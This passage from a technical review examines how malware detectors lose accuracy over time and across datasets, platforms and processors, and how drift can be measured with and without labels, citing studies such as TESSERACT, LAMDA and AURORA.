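The detector's AUC on SOREL-20M, the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was still high, at 94.9%. But the highest-scoring 1% of harmless files outscored nearly two thirds of the malware. Reporting only the AUC would have made the transfer look much better than it was.

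The F1 score is even more misleading for ERMDS, where the detector reached 83.7%. A rule that flags every file has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of malware. Vieira and colleagues list 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files, but an F1 of 83.7% would be impossible with those counts and the reported AUC of 55%. The counts are probably swapped, in which case p is 72% and flagging everything gives an F1 of 83.5%. The detector therefore seems to have flagged nearly all the files, including harmless ones, as one would expect if it had learned to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware.

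Another type of model, Extra Trees, was the best of 24 detectors on SOREL-20M, with a TPR of 54.6% at an FPR of 1%, but a developer with only EMBER and BODMAS would have had no reason to choose it. The same problem arose with sandbox-trained detectors, whose sandbox scores did little to predict how they would rank on users' computers.

### Why obfuscated training files made transfer worse

ERMDS made up only about a tenth of the labelled files in the larger training set. Adding it hardly changed the results at home or on TRITIUM, but on SOREL-20M it lowered the TPR from 35.5% to 6.0% and the AUC from 94.9% to 65.4%. With an AUC that low, the ranking itself is poor, so changing the threshold would recover little. (The drop on INFERNO at a false-positive rate of 0.1% means much less, because one or two of its 1,432 harmless files determine the threshold.)

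Vieira and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between ERMDS and the other collections. Obfuscation spreads out the feature values within each class, so malicious and harmless files overlap more. For example, if most files in EMBER with very random bytes and few imports are malicious, but ERMDS contains many harmless files like that, the model has to use other features to separate the two classes among the obfuscated files. If those features work only for the tools used to make ERMDS, the model will often misclassify ordinary packed files in SOREL-20M.

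The feature selection may also have contributed. Vieira and colleagues reselected the 384 features after adding ERMDS, so the second detector may have lost some that were useful on SOREL-20M. To separate the two effects, they would have to retrain with the original features.

More varied training data helped in earlier experiments. In one, adding recordings from BitLocker machines improved a disk detector that was later tested on the same kind of machine. ERMDS and SOREL-20M files both differ from the training files, but apparently in different ways.

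### Recognising malware families from images

Some researchers hope that neural networks will find more general patterns if they learn from the whole file instead of a list of chosen features. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues, 2026) turns each file into a greyscale image with one pixel per byte. It trains a network to convert the image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that files from the same family get similar embeddings. A new file is given the family name of the labelled file with the most similar embedding.

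A network trained on the MalImg collection identified the correct family for 94.0% of MalImg's test files. A network trained on another collection, MalNet-Images-Tiny, reached 88.5% on MalImg without retraining. The hardest test used 17,000 files from a different source, in 17 families absent from the training data. Each image showed only the first 50,176 bytes of its file. Accuracy on this test was 73.1%, compared with 5.9% for random guessing.

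These losses are much smaller than the one on SOREL-20M, but the system compared each test file with all the other test files, which were labelled by family. This made the task easier, because the system had about a thousand labelled examples of each new family, possibly including close copies of the file being tested. When it had to choose between five new families with only five labelled examples of each, its accuracy was 45.2%, and with one example of each it was 33.6%. Random guessing would give 20%. The tests also included no harmless files, so they can't show whether such a network would raise false alarms on another collection.

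### Mac programs from a new source

Reporting results at a fixed false-positive rate can hide part of the loss, because researchers often set the threshold on the test files themselves. Montaruli, Oliveri and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection*, kept the threshold from their original data. They trained a detector on 41,129 Mac programs, with most of the harmless ones from the software catalogue Homebrew and most of the malware from VirusTotal in 2023. They then tested it on 4,500 malicious and 4,500 harmless programs, all from VirusTotal, from September to November 2024.

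The TPR rose from 98.5% to 99.5%, which looks like perfect transfer. Montaruli and colleagues describe both figures as results at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the threshold gave that rate only on the original collection. The rate on the new files follows from the F1 score. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless files,

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

A TPR of 99.5% and the reported F1 of 96.74% give an FPR of about 6%. The detector caught slightly more malware but flagged about six times as many harmless programs as intended.

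The result depended strongly on which features the detector used. A detector that used only general features, such as byte counts and section sizes, had a TPR of 90.6% on the new files and, by the same calculation, an FPR of about 10%. One that used only certificates, permissions and other features specific to macOS had a TPR of 99.5% and an FPR of about 2.5%. In the original collection, 65% of harmless programs but only 3% of malicious ones had a valid certificate chain leading back to Apple. Certificates were among the detector's most important features, so this difference probably held in the new files too.

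Montaruli and colleagues also trained separate detectors for Intel processors and for the Arm processors in newer Macs. On the new files, the Arm detector's TPR fell from 97.1% to 73.5%, and judging by its F1 score, it flagged about 18% of harmless programs. Its most important feature was a permission that lets a program generate new code while it runs. In the original collection, nearly all the Arm programs with this permission were harmless. Only 5% of the harmless programs among the new files had it, so its absence no longer suggested malware. Both the date and the source of the harmless files had changed, but a permission is unlikely to become that rare in about a year, so the new source is the more likely cause.

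The processors a program supported also helped predict its label. Some Mac programs contain code for both Intel and Arm. In the original collection, 91% of these were harmless, compared with 76% in the new one. A detector that had learned to classify such programs as harmless would miss more malware as attackers began to support both processors.

### Other processors and connected devices

Each type of processor has its own instruction set, the machine code it can run. The bytes "QQSV" save registers on an Intel processor but mean something else on an Arm one. Raju, Abualhaol and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Cross-Architectural IoT Malware Threat Hunting* that connected devices such as routers and cameras use Arm, MIPS, PowerPC and several other kinds of processor, mostly with some version of Linux.

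Linux programs have a different file format from Windows programs, so many EMBER features have no direct equivalent. Features that exist in both formats can also take different values. For example, a developer can make a program easier to run on different devices by copying all the libraries it needs into the program itself. Such a program may import no functions, which would make it very different from the training data of a detector trained on programs with long import lists.

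*IoT Malware Detection Using Function Call Graph Embedding* reports an accuracy of 99.72% on about 200,000 programs for Arm, MIPS, Intel and other processors. The training and test data both included programs for every type of processor, so this result doesn't show that the detector would work on a type it hadn't been trained on.

Few experiments have measured real transfer. In one, researchers translated machine code into a common form and trained a detector only on programs for 32-bit Intel processors. The detector was 95.7% accurate on programs for MIPS processors, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of processors. All the programs were also for connected devices, so the result doesn't show how a detector trained on ordinary PC software would do.

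Other detectors use hardware performance counters, which are registers in the processor that count events such as executed instructions and failed cache lookups. The counts depend on the chip as well as the program, because a processor with a larger cache usually has fewer failed lookups when running the same code. Some events exist only on certain chips, and a processor can count only a few events at a time. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit as four on Intel chips and six on AMD chips.

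A detector that uses six counters on an AMD computer can't run unchanged on an Intel one. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues measured the effect of using fewer counters, though only on a single Linux system. One neural network's accuracy fell from 82.3% with 16 counters to 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two. These figures don't include the effect of different counts on another chip, so moving a detector between processors could reduce accuracy further.

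*Behavioral fingerprinting to detect ransomware in resource-constrained devices* (Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) describes a ransomware detector built for a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that served as a radio sensor. The detector's inputs include more than 20 counters specific to one Arm processor design and events from the EXT4 file system. Many of these inputs would be missing on a device with another processor and file system. The researchers tested the detector with three ransomware programs on one type of device, so they didn't measure how well it would work elsewhere.

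Transfer tests are rare partly because suitable data is lacking. *Binary-30K* (Bommarito, 2025) compares 13 earlier collections, most of which cover only one operating system, and offers a new one with 29,793 programs for more than 15 types of processor. About 27% of them are malicious. But the harmless programs come only from Windows and Linux, so the Mac and Android files are apparently all malware, and a model could classify them by their format alone. The harmless Windows files are all part of Windows itself, so a model could again learn to recognise Microsoft's software rather than harmless software in general. A fair test of transfer between devices would need harmless and malicious programs for every device, collected from similar sources over the same period.

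## How can drift be measured, with and without labels?

When files have correct labels and reliable dates, drift can be measured by testing the detector on each successive month of files and recording its error rates. But labels often arrive long after the files, and many dates are wrong. Researchers have therefore also developed measures that need only the files' features or the detector's confidence. These measures are available immediately, but accuracy can fall while they stay the same.

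### Testing on later periods

Many malware studies use cross-validation. The researchers shuffle their files, split them into ten parts, and test on each part a model trained on the other nine. The training data then include files newer than those in the test, as well as relatives of most of the malware. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules to remove such advantages:

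- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, malicious and harmless files must date from the same time. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old programs from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to the real share. For Android apps they chose 10%, because estimates ranged from 6% to 16%.

They applied these rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, training on the first year and testing month by month on the other four. Drebin, a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions and system functions, had an F1 score of 0.85 in cross-validation but averaged 0.50 under the rules. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.49. The share of malware in the test data can distort results just as much. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware had an F1 score of 0.39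 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

Even the scores under the rules may be somewhat too high, because Kan and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged.

The averages of 0.50 and 0.49 are values of the area under time (AUT), which the first version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2018), introduced. If Pₖ is the detector's score in test period k, and there are N periods, then

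AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁)/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Each term is the mean of two neighbouring periods, so the first and last periods count half as much as the others. The number of files in a period has no influence. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, a benchmark of 30 Windows detectors, consider this a flaw. In their example, a detector has an F1 of 0 on a period with 2 files and 0.8 on a period with 100, and its AUT is only 0.4. They weight each period by its number of files instead:

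T = Σ (nᵢ / n) × F1ᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of files in period i and n the total. In the example, T is 0.78.

The two scores can also differ when no period is that small, for example when a detector does well in two periods and badly in a third, smaller one.

| Period | Files | F1 | Weight in AUT | Weight in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 25% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 50% | 47.6% |
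| 3 | 100 | 0.40 | 25% | 4.8% |
| Overall | 2,100 | | AUT = 0.725 | T = 0.83 |

AUT measures how well the detector works in an average period, which matters to a customer who needs protection every month. The weighted score measures how well it works on an average file, which matters to a company that scans files in bulk. Which one is more informative here depends on why the third period is small. If the researchers simply collected few files, about 10 of the 100 might be malicious, and missing one would change the TPR by ten percentage points, so it makes sense to give the period little weight. But if the detector really has begun to fail, the weighted score almost hides the failure.

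Weighting by number of files works only if those numbers reflect what users encounter. In EXE-Bench's test data, the last of ten periods holds 18,864 of 43,504 files, or 43%. The creator of the source collection gathered the files in January and April 2022, which probably explains why so many date from those months. The weighted score therefore mostly measures how detectors trained on files from 2017 and earlier performed in early 2022, and is a poor measure of how soon they began to fail.

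The dates are uncertain too. Ponte and colleagues took them from the compilation time in each file's header, which malware authors can forge. VirusTotal submission dates were no better, because only about a third of the files had one and 45% of those dates were later than the collection itself.

A single average doesn't show when a detector fails. Drebin and DeepDrebin had almost the same AUT over four years, but Drebin's was higher in the first year (0.72 against 0.69) and the third (0.39 against 0.35), and lower in the second (0.51 against 0.55). In the last three months both were below 0.15. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating AUT over shorter windows as well.

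*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) adds a measure of the trend, the Theil–Sen slope. This is the median of the slopes between every pair of periods, so one unusually bad month has little effect on it. For the detector in the table, the three slopes are −0.10, −0.40 and −0.25, so the median is a loss of 0.25 per period.

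### Comparing batches of files

Without labels, one can still test whether this month's files look like last month's. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried three ways to do this on Android malware from five families. They sorted each family's samples by date, split them into batches of 50 and described each sample with 470 numbers.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar files are within each batch with how similar they are across the two batches. The similarity of two files a and b is

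k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between their lists of features and σ is a scale taken from the typical distance in the data. Identical files have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. For an old batch x of n files and a new batch x′ of m files,

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(nm) Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each file's comparison with itself. Berruz Chungata and colleagues divide these sums by n² and m² instead, which makes no difference to the test below if the batches are the same size. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the old batch, 0.58 within the new one and 0.45 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.28. If the average similarity between the batches were 0.59, MMD² would be 0, and the batches would look alike.

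A permutation test checks whether 0.28 is more than chance would produce. It pools the two batches, splits the files at random into two new ones, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.28 or more, the p-value is 0.012. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one comparison in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed, or about 18 a year for a vendor who runs the test daily.

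Berruz Chungata and colleagues propose measuring drift with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the files in one batch. A setting limits the share of files that may lie outside. The method then applies the same boundary to the next batch and compares the ratio of outliers to inliers in each. If 5 of the first 50 files lie outside, the ratio is 5/45, or 0.11. If 20 of the next 50 do, it is 20/30, or 0.67. The difference, 0.56, counts as drift if it exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold has to allow for some increase that is likely even without drift, because the boundary was fitted to the first batch, especially with only 50 files and 470 features. The ratio also can't reveal changes inside the boundary, such as one common type of file replacing another.

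Their remaining method relies on clustering. It combines two neighbouring batches and sorts the files into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each file in the group with the nearest centre. The silhouette of a file measures how clearly it belongs to its group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the file's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A file with a = 2 and b = 8 has a silhouette s of 0.75, while one with a = 5 and b = 6 has 0.17. The method averages s over all files in batches 1 and 2, does the same for batches 2 and 3, and reports drift if the two averages differ enough. It may miss steady drift, because if the files change by the same amount from each batch to the next, every pair of batches can have about the same average silhouette. K-means also starts from random centres, so the result can vary a little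 on the same data.

All these comparisons depend on ordering the files correctly by date. Berruz Chungata and colleagues used the latest modification date recorded for each app and accepted any year from 2000 to 2025. Each of their five families has at least one sample dated February 2008 or earlier, although the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Samples with impossible dates end up in the earliest batches, so those batches represent early malware poorly.

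Kalný and colleagues describe another test, which is easier to interpret. They train a random forest to tell last period's files from this period's. An AUC close to 0.5 means the forest does no better than chance, so the periods look alike. The closer the AUC is to 1, the more the files have changed. The only label this test needs is each file's date. Unlike a comparison of one feature at a time, it can detect a change in how features combine.

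### Comparing the rules of decision trees

A drift test on all features weights them equally, whether or not they matter for detection. Kalný and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a new decision tree for each two-month period and comparing the trees. They used the six largest malware families in EMBER2024 and reduced its 2,568 features to ten.

Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "high entropy and few imports". A feature's importance is the share of each rule's conditions that use it, added up over all rules and scaled so that the importances of all features sum to 1. Suppose a tree has two rules. The first has one condition on entropy and one on imports, and the second has a single condition on entropy. The shares add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for entropy and 0.5 for imports, so the scaled importances are 0.75 and 0.25. If these values are swapped in the next tree, the total change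 is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This measure needs some labels, because each new tree has to learn which files belong to the family. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) suggests that another classifier could supply them. But if that classifier has lost accuracy, the new rules will contain its mistakes.

Kalný and colleagues tested whether changes in the rules predict changes in accuracy in the following period. When the trees separated one family from harmless files, no measure predicted accuracy changes in the same way for all families. The total change in importance correlated with the later change in accuracy at 0.8 for the family wacatac but at −0.85 for cosmu, so the same signal would indicate rising accuracy for wacatac and falling accuracy for cosmu.

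Results were more consistent when the trees separated two similar malware families. The best measure was the correlation between the old and new importances. Its relation to the change in accuracy was positive for all six families, averaging 0.42 and ranging from 0.09 to 0.81. This setting is less useful to a vendor, whose detector mainly has to separate malware from harmless software.

All of these correlations are calculated from only a few periods. With six points, a rank correlation of 0.8 isn't significant at the 5% level. When Kalný and colleagues divided the data into a few bursts of activity instead of two-month periods, some correlations were exactly 1 or −1 because there were only three or four points to compare. Two-week periods gave more points, but the best average correlation in the comparison with harmless files was only 0.11, which they take as a sign that drift builds up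 slowly.

Rules are useful because an analyst can read them and see which features have changed. Jurečková and Jureček compare rule sets by the share of files on which they disagree, and report that this detected drift with 92% accuracy in six families. However, their "evolved" malware came from a program that altered existing samples until they evaded a detector, which may be a larger and more sudden change than real evolution. They also set the alarm threshold halfway between the average distances with and without drift, but a vendor would not know the average with drift in advance.

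### Confidence in a single verdict

A detector can also be fairly reliable overall but wrong about an unusual file. Transcend, a framework from 2017, and its successor Transcendent by Barbero and colleagues look for such cases with conformal p-values. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, set out the calculation. The developers keep some labelled files out of training, as a calibration set, and give each a score α for how badly it fits its class. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the detector assigns to that class. The p-value of a new file is

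p = (number of calibration files with a score of at least α) / (number of calibration files)

counting only calibration files of the class that the detector predicts for the new file.

Suppose ten harmless calibration files have the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. The detector classifies a new file as harmless with a probability of 85%, so its score α is 0.15. Two of the ten calibration files score at least that high, so p = 0.2. If the detector classifies a second file as harmless with a probability of 60%, α is 0.40 and p = 0.1. If the developers reject verdicts with p below 0.15, they keep the first verdict and send the second file to an analyst.

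Calibrating each class separately matters because a detector may be less sure about malware in general than about benign files. If six of ten malicious calibration files scored 0.40 or more, a file that the detector calls malicious with 60% probability, and which therefore scores 0.40, would have p = 0.6, and the detector's verdict would be accepted.

The p-values can also measure drift. As long as new files resemble the calibration files, about 10% of them should have a p-value of 0.1 or less, so a much larger share suggests drift. Kalný and colleagues compared the share of verdicts that Transcendent rejected with later changes in accuracy. The average correlation was 0.23, lower than the 0.42 for tree rules, but for one pair of families it was 0.85, compared with 0.36 for the rules. They conclude that the two signals complement each other, but this is uncertain because the paper does not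 specify whether a positive change in accuracy is a gain or a loss. The rule signal measures similarity and the Transcendent signal counts rejections, so if both are useful, their correlations should have opposite signs.

Much depends on the score α. A single neural network often assigns a high probability to the wrong class when a file is unfamiliar. Yumlembam and colleagues train several networks from different random starting points and use their combined uncertainty. If one network puts the probability of malware at 90% and another at 10%, each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, but their average of 50% has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The difference of 0.53 bits measures how much the predictions disagree. If both networks gave 50%, the average would still be 50%, but the difference would be 0. The team tried the average entropy, the entropy of the average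 and the difference between them as α.

Yumlembam and colleagues trained on EMBER and tested on two other collections: BODMAS, whose files are one to two years newer, and a collection of packed programs from the University of California, Santa Barbara. On the packed programs, the incorrect acceptance rate was 22.8% with scores from a single model's probabilities and 16% with scores from the group of networks. They report that rejection of wrong verdicts also improved on the other collections.

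The packed programs date mostly from the same years as EMBER, so this result reflects a different kind of file rather than the passage of time. BODMAS is newer but also comes from another source. The random splits within EMBER and within the packed collection break the first *TESSERACT* rule.

### Whether confidence stays reliable

Rejection helps only if the low-confidence verdicts are the wrong ones. Herzog and colleagues built the AURORA framework to test this on Android apps. They trained ten classifiers, and four versions of Transcendent, on 67,953 apps from 2021, then tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, a span of 30 months. Each month, they updated the classifiers with labels for 400 apps on which the classifiers were uncertain. Some classifiers offer more than one confidence measure, so there were 16 combinations.

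In one of the tests, Herzog and colleagues use only the order of confidence. They sort the verdicts from most to least confident, calculate the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and average these rates. If one of four verdicts is wrong, the best order puts it last, which gives error rates of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 and an average of 0.06. If the wrong verdict comes first, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52. They then subtract the best possible average from the actual one, so a perfect order scores 0. Errors made with high confidence raise the score most, which is appropriate because a rejection system would let them through.

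DeepDrebin's confidence scores ranked its verdicts best, although DRMD had the highest F1. CADE measures how far an app lies from the centre of its class. Of the 1% of its verdicts with the highest confidence, 16.8% were wrong, compared with about 8% of all verdicts. Its errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical, whereas the method assumes that errors lie far from the centre.

The table shows three results besides F1. The third column gives the share of a month's errors that were among the 400 apps the classifier was least certain about. Picking 400 apps at random would find 11.7% of the errors. The fourth gives the change in F1, in percentage points, when the classifier withholds its least certain verdicts, with a threshold set to reject about 400 a month. The last gives the probability that a wrong verdict has lower confidence than a correct one, for the first and last six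 months. Confidence scores assigned at random would give 0.50.

| Classifier and confidence measure | F1 on all apps | Errors among the 400 | Change in F1 from rejection | Ranking of errors, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, probability | 43.5% | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.74 to 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, probability | 38.5% | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72 to 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent, p-value | 38.4% | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71 to 0.61 |
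| HCC, probability | 39.1% | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| HCC, fit with nearest training apps | 39.1% | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62 to 0.48 |
| CADE, distance from class centre | 38.3% | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56 to 0.51 |

Fewer than a third of each method's errors were among the 400 apps. In 13 of the 16 combinations, confidence predicted errors less well over time. The two HCC rows come from the same verdicts, so the difference between them is due entirely to how confidence is measured.

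Rejection lowered F1 for nine of the 16 combinations, even though all of them found more errors than random selection would. This happened because F1 counts correct detections but not correct verdicts on harmless apps. Suppose a detector catches 100 malicious apps, misses 100 and raises 100 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.50. Withholding 50 of the correct detections, 50 false alarms and 20 misses removes 70 errors and only 50 detections, but lowers F1 to 0.43. A measure that mostly rejects "harmless" verdicts avoids this loss, even if it ranks errors poorly overall. Rejected apps also go to analysts, who may still recognise the malware, so a lower F1 on the remaining apps doesn't mean that the whole system catches less.

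Analysts' workload also drifted. Herzog and colleagues reset each threshold every month using confidence scores from the previous six months. CADE with ordinary probabilities should then have sent about 12% of apps to analysts, but it sent 24%. Most other combinations sent fewer apps than planned, and for nearly all of those the gap widened over time. Kaya and colleagues saw a larger jump in workload when they moved the rejection method ReAct from a sandbox to users' computers.

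All 16 combinations lost F1 on these data, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. On three older collections of Android apps, where the team ran five of the methods, F1 mostly stayed level or rose, but the confidence scores could still become worse at identifying errors. With 50 new labels a month on one of these collections, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, while the score for how well its confidence ranked errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A vendor would have needed to track both measures to judge that detector correctly.

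### Changes that the features don't show

Unlabelled data can't reveal a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same, however good the statistical test. If attackers learn to imitate a common harmless pattern and the pattern becomes no more frequent overall, the detector misses much more malware, but MMD, the outlier ratio and the silhouettes stay the same. The p-values don't change either, because the detector gives the same features the same score.

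Tests can also report drift that doesn't affect a detector's accuracy. If a new compiler changes the headers of half of all new programs, every test in this section that compares whole batches of files may report drift, even though a detector that relies on imports and text strings will be as accurate as before. Large samples make this problem worse, because with a million files a permutation test can find a statistically significant difference that is far too small to affect any verdict.

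Labels for a random sample of recent files would settle both cases, but a small sample gives only a rough answer. If 10% of apps are malicious, 400 random apps contain about 40 malicious ones, and a TPR estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If malware makes up 1 file in 10,000, a random sample of 400 will usually contain none. The 400 apps selected each month in AURORA can't replace a random sample because they are the ones each classifier was least certain about, and its accuracy on them may differ greatly from its accuracy on the rest.

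## How much accuracy do detectors lose as malware changes over time?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a detector's usefulness. One detector trained mostly on Windows programs still caught 94% of malware in the twelve weeks after its training data ended, at a false-positive rate of 1%. An Android detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 missed about half of the malware from 2016 and 2017 and nearly two thirds from later years. Four tests on one ransomware collection showed no clear loss. Some of this variation comes from how researchers collected and labelled their test files, so a falling score doesn't always mean malware has changed.

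### What changes over the years

The most obvious change is the arrival of new malware families, which may have features that were absent from the detector's training data or that it learned to treat as harmless. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of just over 1 million Android apps, includes 1,380 malware families, 259 of which first appeared in the collection in 2019.

Established families change too, as their developers rewrite code to escape detection. The Android trojan SoumniBot obfuscates its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Many detectors take their features from this file. But of the ten families that occurred in every year of LAMDA from 2013 to 2024, six kept fairly stable features throughout, while three changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. Old methods can also return. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in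 ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) mentions trojans based on text messages, which became rarer and then reappeared.

Harmless software changes along with its platform. Sabbah and colleagues point out that Google deprecated permissions for text messages and call logs in Android 9. A detector that relied on those permissions lost some of its evidence about newer apps, whether malicious or harmless.

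Finally, antivirus engines revise their verdicts. Haque and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four engines on VirusTotal had flagged it, and harmless if none had. When they compared these labels with more recent verdicts, they found that 2,985 of the 369,906 apps they had labelled malicious now counted as harmless. A revised label changes a detector's measured accuracy even if the app and the detector stay the same.

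### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

Haque and colleagues described each app with 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, but held out the last month of each year to test the detectors on apps from around the same time. They also tested them on apps from two later periods, 2016 to 2017 and 2018 to 2025. The collection has no apps from 2015. The table gives the F1 score and the share of malware missed.

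| Detector | F1, 2013–14 | F1, 2016–17 | F1, 2018–25 | Missed, 2013–14 | Missed, 2016–17 | Missed, 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Neural network | 97.2% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 64.4% |
| XGBoost | 97.1% | 55.8% | 42.8% | 2.2% | 53.8% | 68.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 95.0% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 4.8% | 55.6% | 69.9% |

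LightGBM's false-positive rate fell over time, from 2.7% in the first test to 1.9% and then 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behave more consistently over time, but that would explain a steady rate better than one that halves. Another possible reason is that newer apps, both harmless and malicious, contain fewer of the features that the detector learned to associate with malware, which would lower all their scores. In that case, lowering the alert threshold would catch some of the missed malware, but not all of it, because LightGBM's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 99.6% to 78.0%.

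The decline behind these averages is uneven. The standard deviation of LightGBM's false-negative rate for 2016 and 2017 is almost 31 percentage points. If repeated training runs gave similar results, the detector missed about 20% of malware in 2016 and about 80% in 2017. Haque and colleagues do report a sharp drop in F1 between those two years. F1 rose again in 2019 to 2022, although the training data were even older. A fixed detector can't improve with age, so F1 must also depend on the kinds of app that the collection contains for each year.

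The share of malware in the collection falls sharply in the last few years, and this label shift lowers F1 even if detection rates stay the same. The collection has 41,648 malicious apps from 2022 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, with about 45,000 harmless apps in each of those years. A detector that always caught 36% of malware and flagged 1.3% of harmless apps, which are LightGBM's averages for 2018 to 2025, would have an F1 of 0.52 in 2022, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.03 in 2025. Haque and colleagues interpret the fall in F1 after 2023 as a sign of drift, but the shortage of malware would explain much of it. The false-negative rate doesn't depend on the share of malware, but with only 23 malicious apps in 2025, a single app changes that year's rate by more than four percentage points.

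The decline soon stopped on APIGraph, an older Android collection. Haque and colleagues trained the same types of detector on its apps from 2012. The LightGBM detector missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and 45% in 2015 to 2018. One therefore can't apply a yearly rate of decline from one collection to another.

### New malware or doubtful labels?

LAMDA's records suggest two possible reasons for the collapse in 2017. One is a sudden increase in malware that belongs to no known family. Haque and colleagues used a tool that derives family names from antivirus verdicts. The share of malicious apps it could not place in a family with more than one member was 5% in 2014, 13% in 2016 and 42% in 2017. These apps may be new kinds of malware, or ones to which antivirus engines give only generic names.

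But malware without a family name can't account for the whole collapse. LightGBM detected only about 20% of the malware from 2017. It would have detected 58% if it had missed all the apps without a family name and caught the rest, so it must also have missed most of the malware with one. In 2021, apps without a family name made up 84% of malware, yet the detectors had higher F1 scores than in 2017.

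The other possible reason is poor labels. Of the apps labelled malicious in 2017, 5% now count as harmless, and for 24% the number of engines that flag them has dropped by more than half. The corresponding figures for 2016 are 0.4% and 3%. Labels from 2018 are nearly as unstable as those from 2017, and the detectors also did poorly in 2018. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be harmless apps that several engines wrongly flagged. Even if all of the 24% were harmless, they would account for at most 24 of the roughly 80 percentage points of missed malware in 2017.

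Haque and colleagues also tested the effect of labels by building ten versions of the collection, each containing only malware that a particular number of engines had flagged, from 4 to 13. With 4 engines, LightGBM's F1 was 0.85 in the first test, 0.24 in 2016 to 2017 and 0.13 in 2018 to 2025. With 13 engines, the scores were 0.84, 0.21 and 0.23. Doubtful labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, since detectors failed almost as badly on malware that more engines had flagged.

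The apps' dates are somewhat uncertain. The paper mentions submission dates, but Haque and colleagues' ICLR 2026 slides list the date of the last antivirus scan. If the team sorted apps by scan date, an old app rescanned in 2017 would count as a 2017 app.

### Features last longer or shorter than algorithms suggest

The four detectors in the table use different algorithms but lost similar amounts of accuracy. Sabbah and colleagues also found that the choice of algorithm mattered little. They compared seven algorithms, all with default settings, on KronoDroid, a collection of about 78,000 Android apps from 2008 to 2020. They then tested two large language models, which classified apps after being shown 30 labelled examples. These models' scores also varied between years, but most of the tests used only ten apps per year, too few for a reliable comparison.

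The choice of features had a much larger effect. Sabbah and colleagues trained a random forest on apps from 2008 to 2014 and tested it on later ones. They report 95% accuracy with static features, such as permissions, and 76% with counts of the system calls an app made while running. With a random split that ignored time, the accuracies were 98% and 94%, so accuracy fell by about 3 points with static features and about 18 with system calls.

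This is surprising, because researchers often recommend behavioural features on the grounds that attackers can rewrite their code more easily than they can change what it has to do. But system-call counts describe behaviour only crudely. They may depend on the Android version and on how someone uses the app, and they don't show the purpose of the calls. The result is therefore evidence against system-call counts rather than against behavioural features in general.

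Rare features seem to become outdated faster than common ones. Haque and colleagues repeated their experiment with only the 925 features that varied most between apps, and with a longer list of about 25,000. In 2018 to 2025, the neural network missed 59% of malware with the short list, 64% with the usual 4,561 features and 70% with the long list. However, in 2016 to 2017, the support vector machine's false-positive rate was 17% with the short list, compared with 5% with the usual features.

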